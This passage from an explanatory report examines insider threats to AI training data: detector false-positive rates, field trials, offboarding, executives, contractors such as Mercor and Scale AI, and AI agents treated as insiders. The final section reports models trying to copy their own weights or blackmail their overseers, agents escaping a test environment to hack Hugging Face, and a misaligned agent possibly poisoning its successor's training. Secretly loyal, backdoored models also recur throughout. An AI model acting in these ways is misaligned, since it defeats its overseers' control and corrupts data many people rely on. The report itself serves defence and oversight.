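| 5,000 staff, 5 malicious; 90% sensitivity, 0.1% false positives | 4.5 | 5 | 47% |

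The same detector would seem excellent on the CERT data and poor at the real company. Cutting its false positive rate helps a great deal, but raising its sensitivity hardly helps, because nearly all its errors are false alarms about the many innocent people.

The number of false alerts also depends on how often the software assesses each person. If it wrongly flags 1% of innocent staff every working day, the company gets about 50 false alerts a day, or 12,500 a year.

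Alerts that are right 8% of the time can still be useful. They narrow the search from 5,000 people to about 55, who probably include most of the malicious ones. This would justify discreetly checking the logs but not suspending anyone.

The problem also shrinks if the company watches fewer people. In the earlier example of a company where 42 people could overwrite the dataset, a 1% false positive rate would produce less than one false alert per check on average. Once the company had restricted that power to two administrators, a manager could review everything they did to the data without software to select what to review.

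### Tests with real employees

*Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, by Goldberg, Young and colleagues, describes the most detailed field test here. The researchers ran a collection of detectors on 16 months of records from about 5,500 real employees at an unnamed organisation, with about 1,000 recorded events per person per working day. A separate team added 54 staged incidents to the records, including theft, fraud and sabotage. The people who built the detectors did not know the details of the incidents in advance.

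The system ranked each day of each employee's activity by how unusual it was. Its monthly scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.93 on the scale used for the TrojAI detectors, where guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Even at 0.85, about 15% of ordinary days would rank as more unusual than a typical malicious day, or about 22,500 of the roughly 150,000 in a month.

But investigators may need only one good lead for each incident. In October 2012 the staged incidents included two separate plots, each involving three employees. The best detector ranked a day from one plot 13th and a day from the other 17th out of the 150,000. An analyst who started at the top of the list and spent about five minutes on each day would have reached both within an hour or two. However, Goldberg and colleagues identified the best detector only afterwards, and a different one was usually best the next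 month.

They had also built a detector specifically for sabotage, but knowing roughly what kind of insider to look for helped less than one might expect. They compared the detector with the combined system on seven incidents. On six of them, the detector scored between 0.49 and 0.69, in some cases no better than guessing, while the combined system scored between 0.72 and 0.88.

The test could not measure the false positive rate, because nobody knew whether any of the real employees were doing something wrong. The staged incidents also may not have resembled the behaviour of an actual saboteur.

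Real trials of insider threat detection tools are scarce. Agrafiotis, Erola and colleagues attribute the lack of data to privacy and ethical concerns in *Validating an insider threat detection system*. Researchers at Oxford later persuaded three multinational companies to try their software and had access to real data for more than a year. Erola, Agrafiotis and colleagues describe the trial in *Insider-threat detection* and say that hardly anyone had shown such tools to be effective in real environments.

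Newer systems combine evidence from many logs and use a language model to sort the alerts. Canale tested several in a simulation of a large technology company with 200 employees. The attacks included attempts to steal model weights and insiders' abuse of their privileges. The best complete system caught 61% of attacks, with 5.8 false alarms a day. It caught only 17% of the attacks whose types Canale had not used to tune it, and data poisoning would be a new type for most detectors.

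Without restrictions, the language model removed 90% of the false alarms it received but also dismissed between 31% and 44% of the real attacks. The complete system avoided most of these errors by sending the most serious alerts straight to human analysts.

Canale also tried the detection methods on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which included the activity of security testers posing as attackers. When limited to ten false alarms a day, the methods detected this activity only once. The laboratory's records came from a single source, whereas the simulation had 35 kinds of log and enough information to link each person to their devices and accounts. An AI company would therefore need to collect much more than login records for this software to work.

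### Deterrence, grievances and whistleblowers

Monitoring may discourage people who think they would get caught, but the sabotage cases give mixed support for this. Most of the saboteurs tried to hide, so they presumably cared about getting caught, but 85% had not considered how severe the consequences could be. The study includes only people who committed sabotage, so it cannot show how many other angry employees monitoring deterred.

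Monitoring may also create resentment. An engineer who learns that security staff read their messages because of a false alarm has a new grievance, and most saboteurs had a grievance before they acted. If the hypothetical company above told every engineer it had wrongly flagged, it would have about 50 such engineers after one round of checks. No study here measures whether monitoring deters more sabotage than this resentment causes.

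Supportive management avoids this problem. Keeney and colleagues recommend formal grievance procedures and early conversations with people who have lost a promotion or fallen out with a manager. The Software Engineering Institute's *Common Sense Guide* reports a link between support and good behaviour, but this doesn't prove that one causes the other, since employees who already dislike a company may both misbehave and say that it doesn't support them. Still, talking to an unhappy engineer takes little effort and is worth doing even if the engineer would never have tampered with the dataset. It would do little to stop someone planted by a foreign government.

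A company that fears foreign governments may watch staff of particular nationalities more closely. The sabotage cases don't support profiling, because the insiders came from varied racial and ethnic backgrounds and were between 17 and 60 years old. Espionage is different because a state may find it easier to pressure its own citizens or their relatives at home.

Even then, nationality is a poor guide. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 employees come from one country and are five times as likely as their colleagues to be malicious. If the company has five malicious employees, about two would be in that group and three outside it. By singling out that group, the company would treat about 498 innocent people as suspects and still miss most of the culprits. It would also give those 498 people a reason not to report anything odd they noticed.

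Monitoring may also deter whistleblowers. An employee gathering evidence of wrongdoing may open and copy files outside their usual work, as a thief would. If staff know that software flags this, they may keep quiet, and the company would lose a source of warnings. At OpenAI, some employees raised concerns about security even before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, according to five people quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Several former employees were not surprised when the company found the hidden recorder.

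California's SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models from punishing employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a danger of catastrophic harm or a violation of SB 53. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

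The protection is narrow. It would probably cover a safety researcher who discovered that a secretly loyal model could help somebody carry out a massacre, but probably not a data engineer who suspected a colleague of taking bribes from a flour company, although other employment laws might help the engineer. A company can voluntarily offer wider protection. It could also reduce the conflict by monitoring the systems that hold training data rather than everyone's private messages.

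### Background checks

Companies also try to avoid hiring dangerous people. In the sabotage study, 30% of the insiders had a previous arrest, including 18% with an arrest for a violent offence. This is weaker evidence for background checks than it seems, because the study does not give the arrest rate among similar employees who did not commit sabotage, and 96% of the saboteurs were men, whom police arrest much more often than women. A company that rejected every applicant with an arrest record would still have hired 70% of these saboteurs.

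A check at hiring also cannot detect a grievance that develops later. Most of the saboteurs acted after something went wrong at work. According to the indictment, Linwei Ding had worked at Google for more than two years before he began uploading its files. Repeating the checks every few years might reveal new debts or undeclared business interests, but it would be more intrusive.

Martin and Mercer say that many established personnel security practices have only limited evidence to support them. Identity checks have a clearer purpose than most, because they could stop applicants who use stolen identities to get IT jobs. In-person interviews and calls to previous employers would make that fraud harder, without having to predict how an honest applicant will behave in five years.

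### Removing access when people leave

The evidence for removing access promptly is much better. Former employees and contractors carried out 59% of the attacks that Keeney and colleagues studied. In 26% of all the cases, the insider could attack after leaving because the employer had not disabled their access. In two cases the employer had deliberately let the person keep some access, and the person used it for the attack.

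Disabling one account is not enough to keep an insider out. In another 31% of the cases, the employer had disabled the insider's access but the insider got in anyway. One company immediately closed a dismissed administrator's account but forgot about remote access through the firewall and did not change the main administrator password. The administrator got back in after working hours and took the system down for three days. In 65% of the 26 cases with information about shared passwords, the employer had not changed them when someone left. PropertyCasualty360's *Secret Service CERT Analyze Insider Computer Sabotage* (2005) quotes Dawn Cappelli, one of the study's researchers, who said that some employers completely neglect to disable access and others overlook a single gap.

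These figures are more than twenty years old, and many companies can now close most of a person's accounts at once. But training pipelines still have many gaps. A departing data engineer may know the password of the automated account that runs the filters, or have a copy of the key to a storage system. A contractor's annotators may share a login. The company needs a list of these shared passwords and keys before anyone leaves, and it should change every one that the departing person knew.

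Removing access on an employee's last day can be too late. Some saboteurs planted destructive code while still employed and set it to run after they left. xAI alleges that a former engineer copied files shortly before resigning. When someone leaves, the company could therefore use its logs to review what they downloaded and changed in their final weeks. If an engineer made 20 changes to the training data during that time, a colleague could reread all of them in an afternoon.

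## Executives, contractors and AI agents with access to training data

A company has less control over executives and outside contractors than over its own engineers. When an engineer leaves, it can close their account and change every password they knew, but a chief executive gives the security team its orders, and a contracted annotator works for another firm. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, raise different problems because insider-threat programmes are designed for human insiders.

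### Executives who can overrule the controls

Most executives don't need to edit training data, so a company can withhold write access from them, including its chief executive. But an executive can still tell someone else to change the data. A data engineer can question or refuse an odd request from a colleague. If the request comes from the chief executive, the engineer may assume there is a good reason for it, and could be fired for refusing.

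Banerjee and Aarne argue that executives face weaker constraints than other insiders. Executives can override controls and explain away unusual access, and they may be able to influence the internal reviews that would examine their conduct. Banerjee and Aarne cite the scandals at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as evidence that power without accountability is dangerous. Volkswagen is the closest parallel, because its cars ran software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. However, all three companies were caught, so their cases are weak evidence of how often executives would tamper with an AI model.

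Banerjee and Aarne expect executives to be more tempted to train secretly loyal models if one company's models suddenly become much more capable. An executive could use such a model to influence government policy and public debate on a large scale. There is no known case of this.

Tampering is also harder to define when an executive does it. An engineer who changes training data without permission has broken the rules, but a chief executive can grant permission. Suppose the head of the company that makes the cooking assistant owns shares in the flour company and orders staff to add recipes that favour that company's brand. Even if every approval form carried the right signatures, the change would still breach the model's integrity, because the assistant's maker has hidden it from the people who use and check the assistant.

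*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also distinguishes disclosed loyalties from secret ones. A cooking assistant that admits to promoting one brand of flour, for example, is just an advertisement. If a company discloses a loyalty, perhaps in a model spec (a document that describes how its model should behave), regulators, customers and journalists may be able to deal with it. They cannot respond to a loyalty they don't know about, so the paper argues that secret loyalties need technical defences. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the boundary is already blurred in human organisations, since news networks and social media companies enforce their own editorial lines.

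### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether anyone intended a model to favour its owner, as when, in July 2025, Grok 4 searched for Elon Musk's opinions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this at the first attempt by asking Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanding a one-word answer. Grok searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject, wrote in its displayed reasoning that his stance "could provide context, given his influence", and answered "Israel".

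The behaviour was inconsistent. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed the wording to ask whom "one" should support, Grok gave a long answer with a table comparing the two sides.

Grok also repeated its system prompt on request. The prompt did not mention Musk, and it included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of controversial questions. Willison thought the behaviour was probably unintended. His best guess was that Grok had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, so it looked up Musk's views when asked for its own.

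xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Two days before, according to The Decoder (2025), the company had said that it was also working on a fix to the underlying model.

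This explanation fits the inconsistent results and the lack of any instruction about Musk. But outsiders could not rule out other causes, because a prompt does not reveal what a company trained its model on. Fast Company Middle East reported that xAI had launched Grok 4 without a system card, the technical document that AI companies typically publish with a new model.

Users could see what Grok was doing because it displayed its searches. If xAI had trained Grok on many of Musk's opinions, Grok might have given the same one-word answer without searching, and Willison would have had much less to investigate.

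Musk also tried to change Grok openly. PolitiFact reported that he had accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised for weeks to overhaul it, and that xAI updated Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend. People could read those instructions and object to them, which they could not have done with a secret change to the training data.

### Who should see the whole pipeline

Controls against junior insiders can make an executive harder to catch. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that separate teams work on different data filters. This keeps any one junior insider from learning how to get past them all, but it also leaves fewer people able to notice what a senior insider does.

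Suppose a company has forty data engineers who can all inspect the whole pipeline. It then splits them into five teams that each see one stage, and lets only three senior people see everything. An engineer who takes a bribe now knows how to get past one filter instead of five. But if one of the three senior people is the culprit, only two others can see enough to notice.

If each person who can see everything has a 10% chance of spotting and reporting a suspicious change, there is about a 98% chance that at least one of 39 honest engineers will report it, compared with 19% for two senior colleagues. The 98% figure is surely too high, because people often assume that somebody else will speak up, but the difference would probably still be large.

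The company could reduce this problem by keeping the filters secret and sharing the record of changes. All forty engineers might see that somebody added 262 files on 3 March, which account did it and who approved it, but not the filtering rules themselves. An executive who ordered the change would then have to worry about forty people asking questions. The record would reveal some information, such as when the company was preparing to train a new model. Nobody appears to have tested whether staff would read such a record or report what they found.

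### Rules that would bind a chief executive

The main proposals for restraining leaders are outside audits, access rules without exceptions for executives, and published descriptions of how a model should behave.

| Remedy | What it makes harder | How an executive might weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Hiding a loyalty from everyone outside the company | Choose a friendly auditor or restrict what it can examine |
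| Access rules that also cover leaders | Ordering a quiet change to the data or the model | Put pressure on the approver, or replace them |
| Published description of intended behaviour | Explaining away a loyalty as a design choice | Keep the wording vague, or secretly ignore it |

Executives' names are public, which helps an outside auditor test a model for loyalty to one of them. However, Lamerton and Roger rarely exposed a loyalty by questioning the model, even when the auditor knew whom it was loyal to, and they recommend inspecting the training data as the first line of defence. An executive who lets the auditor only talk to the chatbot could therefore advertise an independent audit that was unlikely to find anything.

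Banerjee and Aarne propose access rules that require several people to authorise the release of any new model. A log would show who approved it, what tests they ran and how they intended the model to behave. Even if the chief executive gets their way, the log would make it hard for them to deny their part in the decision later. The second approver should be somebody the chief executive cannot simply dismiss, perhaps a security officer who answers to the board.

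A published description of a model's intended behavior achieves little alone, since a company can train the model to do something else, but it gives auditors and users something to check the model against. From July 2025, someone who caught Grok consulting Musk's posts could point to a written instruction that it should not rely on his stated beliefs, whereas before they could say only that the behavior was strange.

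Access rules probably deserve priority, because they can stop a change before it reaches the model and don't require anyone to guess at hidden behavior in the trained model. They are weakest at a company whose chief executive also controls the board. A legally required outside audit would be harder for that executive to avoid than the company's access rules.

### How contractors supply training data

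AI companies buy much of their post-training data from other firms. Typically, the AI company writes instructions, and the supplier recruits people to follow them, checks some of the results and delivers a batch of examples. Some suppliers employ many annotators for simple labelling, while others find specialists. Mercor recruits engineers, lawyers and doctors whose judgement AI companies need, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Dina (2026) in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*.

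The AI company's controls mostly don't extend to the supplier. The company can decide what its engineers may edit, but it may never learn who wrote a particular demonstration. Martin and Mercer note that the ethical values of the people who do this work are largely unknown, even though their judgements help shape how a model behaves.

Contractors may also see private material. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that staff at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. If contractors do review conversations on that scale, an AI company has to ensure that they keep those conversations confidential, as well as protect the integrity of its data.

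### Spam, stolen files and false identities

The best-documented failure of data quality occurred at Scale AI, a large data-labelling company. Its "Bulba Experts" programme was meant to provide specialists to help train Google's AI systems, according to Futurism's summary of internal documents that the magazine Inc. obtained. Between March 2023 and April 2024, independent contractors flooded the programme with what the documents called spam: gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT models. Many of the contractors still got paid.

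The contractors seem to have wanted money for little work, and there is no sign that they were trying to change how Google's models behaved. It is unclear how much of the spam reached a model. But a supplier that pays for gibberish would probably also pay for a carefully written example with a hidden purpose. Better quality checks might catch lazy contractors but reward a saboteur, who has good reason to do careful work.

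The buyer's records would also wrongly credit a human specialist with the AI-written answers. Hidden traits pass through AI-written text only between models built on the same base, so unlabelled text from an OpenAI model would pose more of this risk to OpenAI than to Google.

Mercor's 2026 data breach was a theft by outsiders. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. The code collected login details. Developers found and removed it within hours, but programmers typically download the library millions of times a day. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

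A second group, Lapsus$, said it had taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Mercor did not answer Fortune's questions about the claim. Unconfirmed reports suggested that the hackers had also accessed customers' datasets and details of the customers' secret projects. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reported that Meta had suspended its work with the company. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating.

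These reports concern data that was stolen, not altered. Still, someone with a contractor's login could do anything the contractor could, which might include submitting training examples. The breach apparently did limited damage to Mercor's business. Dina reports that by July the company was in early talks to raise money at a $20 billion valuation, twice that of the previous October.

Contractors may also lie about who they are. Thousands of North Korean IT workers have used stolen identities to get remote jobs in the United States and other rich countries, according to Fortune. The FBI estimates that the scheme earned the North Korean government from hundreds of millions of dollars to $1 billion over five years. Most of these workers seem to want a salary, which gives them a reason to do the job properly.

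Their access can still become more dangerous later. BISI's *North Korea Uses AI-Generated Workers to Infiltrate European Firms* cites a US case in which such a scheme led to unauthorised access to export-controlled technical data at a defence contractor, and warns that jobs in AI could expose training data and safety mechanisms in the same way. There is no well-known case of one of these workers poisoning data at an annotation firm.

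| Problem | Example | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Poor work | A contractor who writes false information because they are rushing | Finishing quickly |
| Fraud | Payment for gibberish or AI-written answers; a job obtained with a stolen identity | Money |
| Theft | The data that Lapsus$ says it took from Mercor | Extortion |
| Deliberate poisoning | No well-known case at a data contractor | Changing how the finished model behaves |

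### What a buyer can check

Banerjee and Aarne recommend treating data bought from suppliers with extra suspicion. They suggest that suppliers could provide a record of everyone who handled the data, but say researchers still need to develop reliable ways for suppliers to prove their data is sound. A digital signature on a batch would not be enough, because a signed batch can still contain examples written by someone with bad intentions.

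Preference labels are the easiest contributions to check. Suppose a buyer sends 5% of all comparisons to a second annotator, and one annotator has deliberately chosen the worse answer 200 times. About ten of those choices would be checked, and the annotator would stand out for disagreeing with colleagues on nearly all of them. This method is much less useful for demonstrations. Two honest cooks will write different recipes for the same loaf, so a difference between them doesn't show that either is acting in bad faith.

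A buyer can also limit how much any one person contributes. Boisvert and colleagues needed about 100 poisoned demonstrations to corrupt a shopping agent, so a limit of 50 per contractor would have prevented any one contractor from doing this alone. A safety classifier would need a much lower limit, since 32 poisoned examples were enough to corrupt one.

False identities would defeat such a limit, because a person with three accounts could submit 150 demonstrations. Identity checks at annotation firms therefore protect the training data as well as the payroll. The buyer could ask the supplier how it verifies contractors and interview a few of them by video, although a contractor can pass the interview and then let someone else use the account.

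Closer monitoring also has drawbacks. Recordings of contractors' screens could help show that they wrote their own answers, but the supplier then has to keep the recordings safe. The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, records at least seven class actions after a breach at Mercor exposed contractors' biometric data and computer screenshots. The plaintiffs also object to how Mercor monitored them.

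The buyer should keep its own record of which contractor produced each example, under a code number if privacy requires it. After an incident, it could then remove all of one person's work. It should not rely on the supplier for this record, because suppliers can shut down. Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reports that the annotation firm Sama began winding down in November 2026. A former customer that found poisoned labels several years from now might have nobody to ask who wrote them.

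### AI agents as insiders

AI agents now write most of the code at leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research. An agent that writes filters or generates demonstrations needs much the same access as the engineer who used to do that work. Banerjee and Aarne worry that a misaligned agent, one whose goals differ from what its developer intended, could tamper with its successor's training so that the new model shared those goals. In early 2026 they thought models probably could not do this yet.

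Pistillo and colleagues propose extending insider-risk programmes to AI models. Their memo concerns government agencies rather than training data, but the argument applies to both. A person becomes an insider risk by having authorised access and doing harm with it, intentionally or not, and an AI model can meet both conditions. But many US government policies refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the programmes based on them may not cover models.

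Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing whether a model misuses its access in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and restricting it so that no harm follows if testing and monitoring fail. An agency would also decide in advance what behaviour should lead it to revoke a model's access. They call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, but acknowledge that a model that misbehaves in an artificial test will not necessarily do so at work.

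Martin and Mercer argue that access limits, monitoring and investigation carry over well from human insiders to AI agents. Monitoring may even be easier to justify for agents, since it doesn't invade an employee's privacy or create a grievance. They also warn that an agent could gradually gain more access than it needs, as employees often do, for example by telling an administrator that it cannot finish a task without the extra access.

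Vetting methods designed for people work poorly on AI agents. A model has no passport to check or former manager to contact, and there is no established register of past misconduct by AI systems. The nearest equivalents are tests before use, the developer's documentation and an assessment of the training data. A company might evaluate a model in a day, whereas judging a person's trustworthiness takes much longer. But researchers have studied human behaviour for more than a century, and Martin and Mercer say there is no comparable body of knowledge about AI systems.

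Two-person approval may also offer less protection when one copy of a model proposes a change to the dataset and another copy approves it, because both may have the same flaw or the same secret loyalty. Martin and Mercer suggest using models from different companies to check each other's work. A human approver would be more independent still, but might struggle to keep up with agents that propose hundreds of changes a day.

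In 2025, Martin and Mercer saw little danger that an AI system would turn hostile because its owner planned to retire it. Their view now looks less certain. Pistillo and colleagues cite experiments in which models tried to copy their own weights or blackmail the people in charge of them. Even a model that causes no trouble when it is retired can leave poisoned demonstrations behind in the dataset.

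The analogy is weakest on accountability. The prospect of prison deters some employees, but a court cannot imprison an agent, and it may be unclear who should be held responsible for what the agent did. Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* reports that two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and accessed the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The models were intruders there rather than insiders, but an agent able to alter files on such a site could in principle tamper with data that many developers use.

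An AI safety group sued OpenAI over the July incident, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the group's claim that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI says the lawsuit has no merit.

Inside a company, the change log can at least connect an agent's work to a person. Each entry should name the agent, the version of the model behind it and the employee who assigned the task. Otherwise, an engineer bribed to add certain recipes to the training data could tell an agent to add them, and the log would show only the agent's account.
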